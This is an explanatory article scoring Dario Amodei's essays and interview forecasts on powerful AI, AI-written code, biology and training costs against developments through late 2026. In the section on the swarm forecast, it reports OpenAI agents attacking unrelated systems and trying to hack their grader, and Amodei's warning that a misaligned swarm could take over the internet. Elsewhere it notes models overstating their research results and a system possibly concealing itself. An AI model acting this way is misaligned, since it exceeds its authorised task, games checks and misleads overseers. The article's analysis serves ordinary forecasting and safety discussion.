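# Dario Amodei's AI forecasts: what his essays predicted and what happened

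## The essays, their dates and how to score them

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. He began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former employees of OpenAI, as Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) recounts. Since October 2024 he has published long essays on his own site, and seven of them carry dated claims about AI or bear directly on those claims:

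- *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), on what AI could do for medicine, poor countries and democracy if everything goes right.
- *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), a case for keeping advanced chips from China, written a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.
- *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), a plea for research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings.
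- *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), on the risks.
- *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), on laws, including compulsory testing of the most advanced models.
- *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which call on companies to improve their models more slowly and outline legislation to that end.

### What counts as powerful AI

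Most of the dates are dates for one thing. Amodei finds the usual term, AGI (artificial general intelligence), imprecise and loaded with science fiction, so he writes "powerful AI" instead. Amodei defined it in 2024 by six properties, and he repeated the list in January 2026:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, enough to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
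2. It can use everything a person working remotely can use (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet), with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finish them alone, asking for clarification as a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
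6. The copies can work separately or together, as human colleagues do.

His summary phrase is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

A system must have all six properties at once, and some are harder to meet than others. Amodei noted that models in 2024 already read and wrote at 10 to 100 times human speed. The second property looks like the hardest, because it covers nearly anything a person can do at a screen and requires the system to do it better than the best humans. A system that proves open theorems but edits video worse than a good editor would not meet it.

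In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei used a different standard, giving a date for AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". A system could meet that standard and still trail the best specialists, though he went on to treat the two levels of ability as the same. In a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) cut the list to four properties. It left out the millions of copies and required only abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel winners.

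### Why Amodei expects it soon

His main reason is scaling laws: the observed regularity that more computing power and data in training give predictably better models. He and his co-founders were among the first to document them, while at OpenAI. Amodei illustrates the idea with round numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold rise in cost adds the same 20 points:

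score ≈ 20% + 20% × log₁₀(cost / $1 million)

Steady gains therefore need exponentially growing budgets, and companies have kept providing them. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said Anthropic saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Patel pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for this kind of training.

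Scaling laws support a forecast of better models soon far more firmly than a forecast that models will pass a given threshold by 2027, and Amodei relies on his own judgement to get from the first to the second. In Patel's August 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei explained that researchers can predict a model's average error at guessing the next word, sometimes to several significant figures, but that specific abilities are "very hard to predict". He compared this to weather, where averages are easy to predict but a particular day is not. Predicting a date for powerful AI is much more like predicting the weather on a particular day.

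His other reason is that AI helps to build AI, and he has come to rely on it more. In 2024 he mentioned it in a footnote, writing that it would probably happen, with an effect "smaller than you might imagine". In early 2026 he told Patel that coding models sped up the work by perhaps 15–20%, up from 5% six months earlier. By September he was writing that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly for this reason. He calls the process recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for the end point, when a system designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, and says that AI has not reached that point.

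### Scoring rules, applied to the arrival date

A claim's due date is the last day it can still come true as worded. A claim that something will happen "in 2026-2027" is due on 31 December 2027, so nobody can mark it wrong before then.

How to score a claim once that day passes depends on the kind of claim. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, or probably will, and it counts against the forecaster if the thing doesn't happen. An earliest-date claim is only that something could happen as soon as a given date, so it isn't refuted if the thing hasn't happened by then. A goal is what an organisation is trying to do, and missing it is a failure of execution more than of foresight. Amodei's April 2025 essay contains all three: powerful AI "as soon as 2026 or 2027" (earliest date), Anthropic's aim that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 (goal), and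 a strong bet on a dependable "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years (forecast).

Some claims also carry a condition. If the condition fails, the claim is void, neither right nor wrong.

| Source | Wording | Dates implied | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | From January 2026, no due date | Earliest date |
| Amodei, January 2025 | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | Due 31 December 2027 | Forecast |
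| Anthropic, March 2025 | "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | From late 2026, no due date | Earliest date |
| Amodei, April 2025 | "as soon as 2026 or 2027" | From January 2026, no due date | Earliest date |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "as little as 1–2 years away" | From January 2027 to January 2028, no due date | Earliest date |
| Amodei, June 2026 | "likely" if scaling laws continue "a year or two longer" | Due mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Conditional forecast |

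The 2024 sentence ends with a hedge, "though there are also ways it could take much longer", and the January 2026 sentence has a similar one. The DeepSeek line has none, so it is the only plain forecast in the essays. Its "most likely" could mean "more likely than not" or just "more likely than in any other two years", but the due date is the same either way.

Between October 2024 and January 2026, the earliest date in Amodei's forecasts moved from January 2026 to January 2027, a slip of 12 months in 15. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the latest date moved from the end of 2027 to mid-2028, a slip of about six months in 17. The change is easy to miss because in January 2026 Amodei introduced "1–2 years away" with the words "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*", and the forecast was indeed about as far off as it had been in 2024.

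The press widely quoted two more lines from the January 2026 essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Amodei's view that, if the exponential continues, "it cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI beats humans at essentially everything. He states this conditional forecast with near-certainty, but "a few years" is not a firm deadline. Axios also quoted his scenario of a country of geniuses appearing in "~2027". He offered that as a supposition for thinking about risk, so it does not count as a forecast.

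### What Amodei and Anthropic have said elsewhere

In 2023 Amodei told Patel that, barring a deliberate slowdown on safety grounds, a model might pass for a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation within "two or three years". That meant between August 2025 and August 2026. He put no probability on this forecast. The "50-50" in that interview refers to whether AI would make large biological attacks possible on a similar timescale. The forecast came true as worded. When they met again in early 2026, Patel told Amodei he had been right, but said he had expected such a system to matter more, by automating much of white-collar work.

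In the 2026 interview, Amodei gave a 90% probability that powerful AI would arrive within ten years, and later in the conversation he said 95% or even 99%. He assigned half of the remaining 10% to disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a Mars mission or writing a novel. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, maybe one to three. That means even odds of arrival by early 2028 or early 2029, so a miss would not by itself show that his odds were wrong.

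In the same interview he restated his 2024 essay's forecast as "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", though the essay had said "could". He added that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. Anthropic had already strengthened the claim in the same way. In its public announcement of the March 2025 submission, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this view to Amodei's essay, which does not contain it. The submission itself uses the softer "could emerge", but it also told the White House that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". That unconditional forecast, which drew less notice, has a deadline of 20 January 2029.

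### The biology forecast as a worked example

In 2024 Amodei predicted that powerful AI would give us 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5–10 years. He reasoned that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene editor CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in the field. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people, and often years after they became possible. He took this as a sign that talent is the bottleneck and that much more of it could raise the rate of discovery tenfold. He didn't predict a hundredfold increase because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

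This is a conditional forecast, which Amodei calls "my basic prediction". The 5–10 years start when powerful AI arrives, so until then the forecast has no calendar deadline. Amodei did give one set of dates, "7-12 years from now" on an aggressive timeline, which means late 2031 to late 2036. Subtracting the 5–10 years puts the arrival of powerful AI at about October 2026.

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". The window is again 2031 to 2036, but he now counts from the date of writing and doesn't mention powerful AI. He also says "could" where he previously made a prediction, so the claim would not strictly be refuted if most major diseases remained uncured in 2036. The outcome is easier to check than "50–100 years of progress", which requires estimating what humans would have achieved without AI. But "most", "major" and "cure" still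 need definitions. Talking to Patel, Amodei distinguished inventing a cure from getting it to everyone, and mentioned that polio persists decades after the vaccine.

The two versions are also hard to reconcile with his own arrival date. If powerful AI arrives between mid-2027 and mid-2028, as he suggested in June 2026, the 2024 rule gives a window of mid-2032 to mid-2038. The September window ends up to two years earlier. He may count the period as having already started, but it seems more likely that he was writing loosely in an opening paragraph.

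The September essay also complicates the scoring, because Amodei uses it to ask for slower progress. Scaling laws relate ability to computing power but don't predict how fast progress will be, so companies could slow down and delay powerful AI past mid-2028 even if the laws held perfectly. Strictly speaking, the June forecast would then be wrong, but a fair scorer would record the reason along with the miss.

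### Vagueness and self-interest

Logically, "as early as 2026" is almost unfalsifiable, and the absence of powerful AI that year would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose one person gave powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2026 and another gave it 1%. If it doesn't arrive, the first had assigned 80% to that result and the second 99%, which shifts the odds toward the second by a factor of about 1.2.

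The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, defends the hedge as careful writing, since Amodei wrote "could" and a possibility of that size deserves preparation. He puts his own chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 at under 10%. He also worries that Amodei is less careful in other settings, and that people will remember a failed prediction. Amodei has been less careful elsewhere, but his firmer statements are also what make it possible to score his forecasts. Amodei's 50/50 hunch and Mowshowitz's under 10% are far enough apart that the outcome at the end of 2027 will be real evidence about whose estimate was better.

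It is still unclear who decides whether powerful AI has arrived. Amodei told Patel that "everyone in Washington would know it". The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* names two exceptions: a company might conceal such a system, or the system might conceal itself.

The other complaint is that the forecasts are self-interested, since short timelines help an AI company raise money, recruit and win attention from governments. For example, the March 2025 submission that gave Anthropic's dates also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, tighter controls on chip exports and much wider use of AI in government. Amodei has acknowledged the general problem. In 2024 he wrote that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", and in September 2026 he mentioned accusations of hype. His best reply is that he now wants the industry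 to slow down, and that Anthropic has committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators with employee-like access. This is some evidence that he is sincere, but it is weaker than it seems because most of the slowdown depends on rivals and governments acting too.

Patel argued that if Amodei believed his dates, Anthropic should be buying far more computing power. Amodei answered that the technology might arrive on time but the revenue might come a year or more later. He said that if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing from the end of 2027 and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Anthropic's purchases are therefore consistent with a 50/50 hunch, but not with certainty about 2027. Patel thought they were just as consistent with a ten-year timeline. Amodei disagreed, and added that he found it hard to see how AI revenue would not reach trillions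 of dollars before 2030. The deadline for that prediction is 31 December 2029.

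## Powerful AI and AI-written code: what had happened by December 2026

Powerful AI had not arrived by early December 2026. AI systems were proving famous open conjectures and working in teams of dozens, but they fell well short of Amodei's standard for remote work, and researchers disagreed about how long the systems could work unsupervised. His January 2025 forecast could still come true, since it runs to the end of 2027.

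### The definition, part by part

The clearest success is in mathematics. Amodei described a system that could prove unsolved theorems, and in November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Many other results came in the same months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within half a year, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

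The same property includes writing extremely good novels, and the models fail at this. Mowshowitz's newsletter describes AIs as "remarkably bad" at writing. Scientific research is a more important test, because it requires choosing a question and recognising which results matter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and that both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original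 work rejected both results. The models therefore meet the first property in mathematics but not in fiction, and whether they meet it in research is still disputed.

AI is furthest from Amodei's standard in remote work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 still fell short on most projects, and matching a freelancer is a lower standard than Amodei's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

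How long AI can work alone is harder to settle. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. In January 2026 the longest time horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing that month that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of passing 40. By early March the estimate for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours.

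In November, METR published a new version of the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a revised set of tasks, some far longer and more open-ended. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would put the record at the top of Cotra's range a month early, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. At that rate, the horizon would reach a month of work after two more doublings, or about seven months.

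METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the human completion times were treated. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the normal spread between people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

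A more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes). The 26.7-hour figure was reconstructed from other benchmark scores, not measured by METR, and Naam's critics have suggested that some of the internal tasks were impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Even so, the internal data are closer to what Amodei had in mind, because his definition describes a good employee, who has to cope with messy work and succeed much more than half the time.

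METR also found that models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities. But the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

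Software rewrites are the best evidence on the other side. Jarred Sumner describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, mostly under one engineer. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a team a year or two (*The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, in the newsletter Engineer's Codex). Both projects amount to weeks of work, but a person stayed in charge of each, and a rewrite starts with a working program to imitate, which is a much clearer target than most employees get. AI can therefore do tasks that take hours, and often days, but whether it can do weeks-long tasks unsupervised is still disputed.

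Evidence on the last three properties is thinner:

- **Robots.** Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, so this property is partly met.
- **Copies.** Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. That growth rate doesn't reveal whether the hardware that trained one model could run millions of copies of it. Speed was already sufficient in 2024.
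- **Teamwork.** Dozens of Claude agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, as Anthropic describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Cooperation among dozens of copies is therefore a fact, at least on a task with a checkable answer.

### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

Amodei made his best-known short-range forecast on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said that in "three to six months" AI would be writing 90% of the code, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. The deadline for the 90% forecast was therefore 10 September 2025. Because he said "may", 10 March 2026 is only the earliest date for the second forecast. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they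 wanted and make the main design decisions, so he was not forecasting that 90% of programmers would be out of work within six months.

The best evidence from Anthropic around the due date is an August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, published as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. They reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of it. The survey did not count lines of code. In October, Amodei told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that the 90% figure was now true within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replied that month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the figure was probably not true of the whole company on a straightforward reading, although some teams may have reached it. In January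 2026, four months after the due date, a company spokesperson gave Fortune a range of 70–90% for Anthropic as a whole.

Elsewhere the share was far lower. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American developers posted to GitHub at the end of 2024. In 2026, months after the deadline, Alphabet put the AI-written share of Google's new code at 50%, little more than half of Amodei's figure.

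| What "the code" means | 90% by 10 September 2025 | Essentially all by 10 March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines written by some Anthropic teams | Probably true | True for some engineers |
| Lines written across Anthropic | Probably false | Close, but probably false |
| Lines written everywhere | False | False |
| Engineering work done without engineers | False | False |

Amodei defended the forecast in his early 2026 interview with Patel. He said it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and called the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion". People had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers, but he sees a long series of steps between the two: AI writes all the lines, then it does most of an engineer's other tasks, such as testing features and setting up computing clusters, then it does all of them, and only after that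 might demand for engineers collapse.

Amodei is right that these are different claims, and critics who judged him on lost jobs were judging a forecast he hadn't made. But he named no company at the Council on Foreign Relations, and "the code" most naturally means code in general. On that reading, his forecast was wrong by a wide margin. If he meant code at Anthropic, his date was perhaps half a year too early, which is a good result for a forecast that many programmers found absurd. In June 2026 he made the more modest claim that AI wrote "most of the code at major AI companies".

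Lines of code are also a poor guide to how much AI helps. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker and colleagues at METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Patel raised this study in the interview, and Amodei answered that the gains within Anthropic were unmistakable. The tools have since improved a great deal, but the result shows how badly people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. The August 2025 survey at Anthropic relied on such judgements.

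At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei moved to a later step in his own series, saying that AI "might be" six to twelve months from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from start to finish. The twelve months end on 20 January 2027. He again hedged with "might", so the forecast would not strictly be wrong if AI fell short. Given the evidence on judgement and long projects, it already looks out of reach for AI to do all of this work by then, though it is arguable that AI could do most of it, at least at companies that have reorganised their work around AI.

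Amodei also told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period ends in May 2030, so the forecast is still unresolved.

### How much AI has sped up Anthropic's research

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was speeding up its own development. If so, the missing parts of powerful AI could arrive sooner than past trends suggest. Researchers from METR, an outside organization, studied the question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

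The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities.

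METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the central estimate, AI alone would then have raised the rate from 1 to about 1.7. In early 2026 Amodei had put the speed-up from coding models at 15–20%. The two figures measure different things, but both fit his account of an effect that grew quickly during the year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

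The number should be treated with caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The measure also favours work with clear answers. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's assessment that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon. METR (2026) also considered it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but called the model a substantial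 step up on verifiable tasks.

The result of a small experiment is in the same direction as the main estimate. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured outcome, and it did not compare either model with working without AI.

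METR's findings also count against the complaint that Anthropic exaggerates, at least on this subject. METR compared the company's public August risk report with a private version and judged that the public one understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

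### The swarm forecast and the training delay

In the September essay, Amodei also added a warning prompted by an incident earlier in the year. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

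The window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027, so the claim is still open. It will be hard to score even then, because it concerns what a swarm could do. A 2027 without a major incident would not refute it, and nobody will test it on the real internet. The most useful evidence would come from evaluators running such swarms on closed networks, and from any smaller incidents.

By then Amodei will have influenced the outcome himself. At the end of November he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will also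 try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

Amodei can affect whether his forecasts come true, because he can delay Anthropic's work on powerful AI. If Anthropic were on course to build it on 1 December 2027, a six-week delay would move the date to 12 January 2028, and his January 2025 forecast would miss by 12 days because of his own decision. A rival might still build it in time, since he says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay makes his forecasts less likely to come true, so he can hardly be using it to improve his record. It could excuse a miss of some weeks, but not one of several years.

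### How other forecasters did

Amodei's errors look smaller beside other people's. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have exceptional records in prediction contests, did worst and expected far too little progress. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the total was $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, would be 32% at the end of 2026, and it was 94% by September.

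The code forecast fits Todd's description of company leaders as right about the direction and too early. But AI has done unusually well on revenue and mathematics scores, so accurate forecasts of them are weaker evidence of when AI will acquire the judgement it lacked on METR's tasks.

Some well-informed people still expect a much longer wait. In a November 2026 debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. In early 2026, Amodei's hunch was that there were roughly even odds of powerful AI by early 2028 or early 2029. The two events are similar enough to compare, though not identical. If neither has happened by the start of 2029, the evidence will favour Erdil's estimate over Amodei's by a factor of about 1.6. If both have, it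 will favour Amodei's by a factor of about 2.5.

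## Training costs, chips and China: the DeepSeek essay

DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model R1 was built on. When R1 came out in January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell about 17%. The low training cost seemed to undermine the case for American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Amodei replied that the cost was roughly in line with past trends and that the limits mattered more than before. Most of his checkable claims about costs and chips come from that reply.

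### The arithmetic behind "on trend"

Amodei describes three dynamics. One is the scaling laws behind his arrival dates. Another is a steady fall in the cost of any given level of ability, as developers find better methods and buy better hardware. He calls the size of each saving a compute multiplier. A 2x multiplier lets a developer reach a 40% score on coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million. If *m* is the product of all the multipliers found so far, his round-number example becomes:

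score ≈ 20% + 20% × log₁₀(*m* × cost / $1 million)

Amodei wrote that leading companies regularly find efficiency gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. Two 2x gains in a year, or about eight 1.2x gains, would cut costs to a quarter.

The remaining dynamic is that companies occasionally change what they scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining, which means training on ever more internet text. In 2024 they began adding a stage of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. Spending on this stage was still so small that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so any company with a strong pretrained model could add it cheaply. Amodei explained R1 this way, and he found it much less innovative than V3.

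Amodei compared V3's training cost with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9–12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". If costs fall 4x a year, an equally good model should by then have cost 3–4x less. But V3 was about 2x worse than Sonnet on the scaling curve, meaning that half of Sonnet's budget would have bought V3's ability when Sonnet was trained. A V3 that cost 8x less than Sonnet (4 times 2) would therefore be on trend. If Sonnet cost $30 million, DeepSeek's $6 million was only 5x less.

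The weak point is the assumed 4x annual fall in costs, which Amodei called a guess. A paper his team published in 2020 measured 1.68x a year, counting only better algorithms. At that rate the expected saving is about 3.4x, and V3 would have been ahead of the trend. For his argument to hold, costs must fall at least 2.5x a year if Sonnet cost $30 million, and slightly more than 4x if it cost $50 million.

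### Was 4x a year right?

Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) is the fullest review of the evidence on training. It draws on two studies by Ho and colleagues and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. All three estimate how much the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls each year.

| Estimate | Yearly saving in training | Range |
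| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's team, 2020 | 1.68x | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Amodei, January 2025 | 4x | A guess |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3x | 2x–40x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 2x–50x |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | 10x | 2x–50x |

Amodei's figure lies inside every range, so these estimates don't show that it's wrong. It may well be too low, though, especially since he meant it to include cheaper hardware, which the later estimates leave out. The range hasn't narrowed since. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on governing AI, still gives 3x to 60x. The top figure matches MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. A commenter on LessWrong, where the essay was also posted, objected that the result depends on a few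 wasteful models, such as Grok 3, whose efficiency later models could easily beat.

It is also unclear what these numbers measure. Ho thinks much of the saving comes from better training data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of it to scale, because some innovations save more computing power in larger training runs. In its experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3x less computing power than an older design in a tiny run and 26x less in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern holds for real models, which are far larger than those tested, a company short of chips also misses part of the savings, which would help Amodei's case for export controls.

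The price of running a model, as distinct from training it, has fallen faster. Amodei gave the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about 10x less to use. That works out to 10^(12/15), or about 6.3x a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13x a year. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75x a year, and the rate slows to 4.7x two years later. In the most striking case, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, less than 18 months later.

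The 13x figure doesn't show that 4x was wrong for training, because prices also depend on hardware and competition. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. As *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes, that left a gain of about 3x a year, close to Amodei's guess.

### Budgets and competitors

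Amodei predicted that companies would spend any savings on smarter models, so budgets would keep rising, and they have. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending grows about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, but training has also grown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the computing power used to train the largest models at about 5x a year. GPT-5 was an exception, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model and used less computing power than it had for GPT-4.5.

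Amodei also said that US companies would soon match DeepSeek's savings. They rarely publish training costs, but GPT-5 and OpenAI's steep price cuts are signs that they did.

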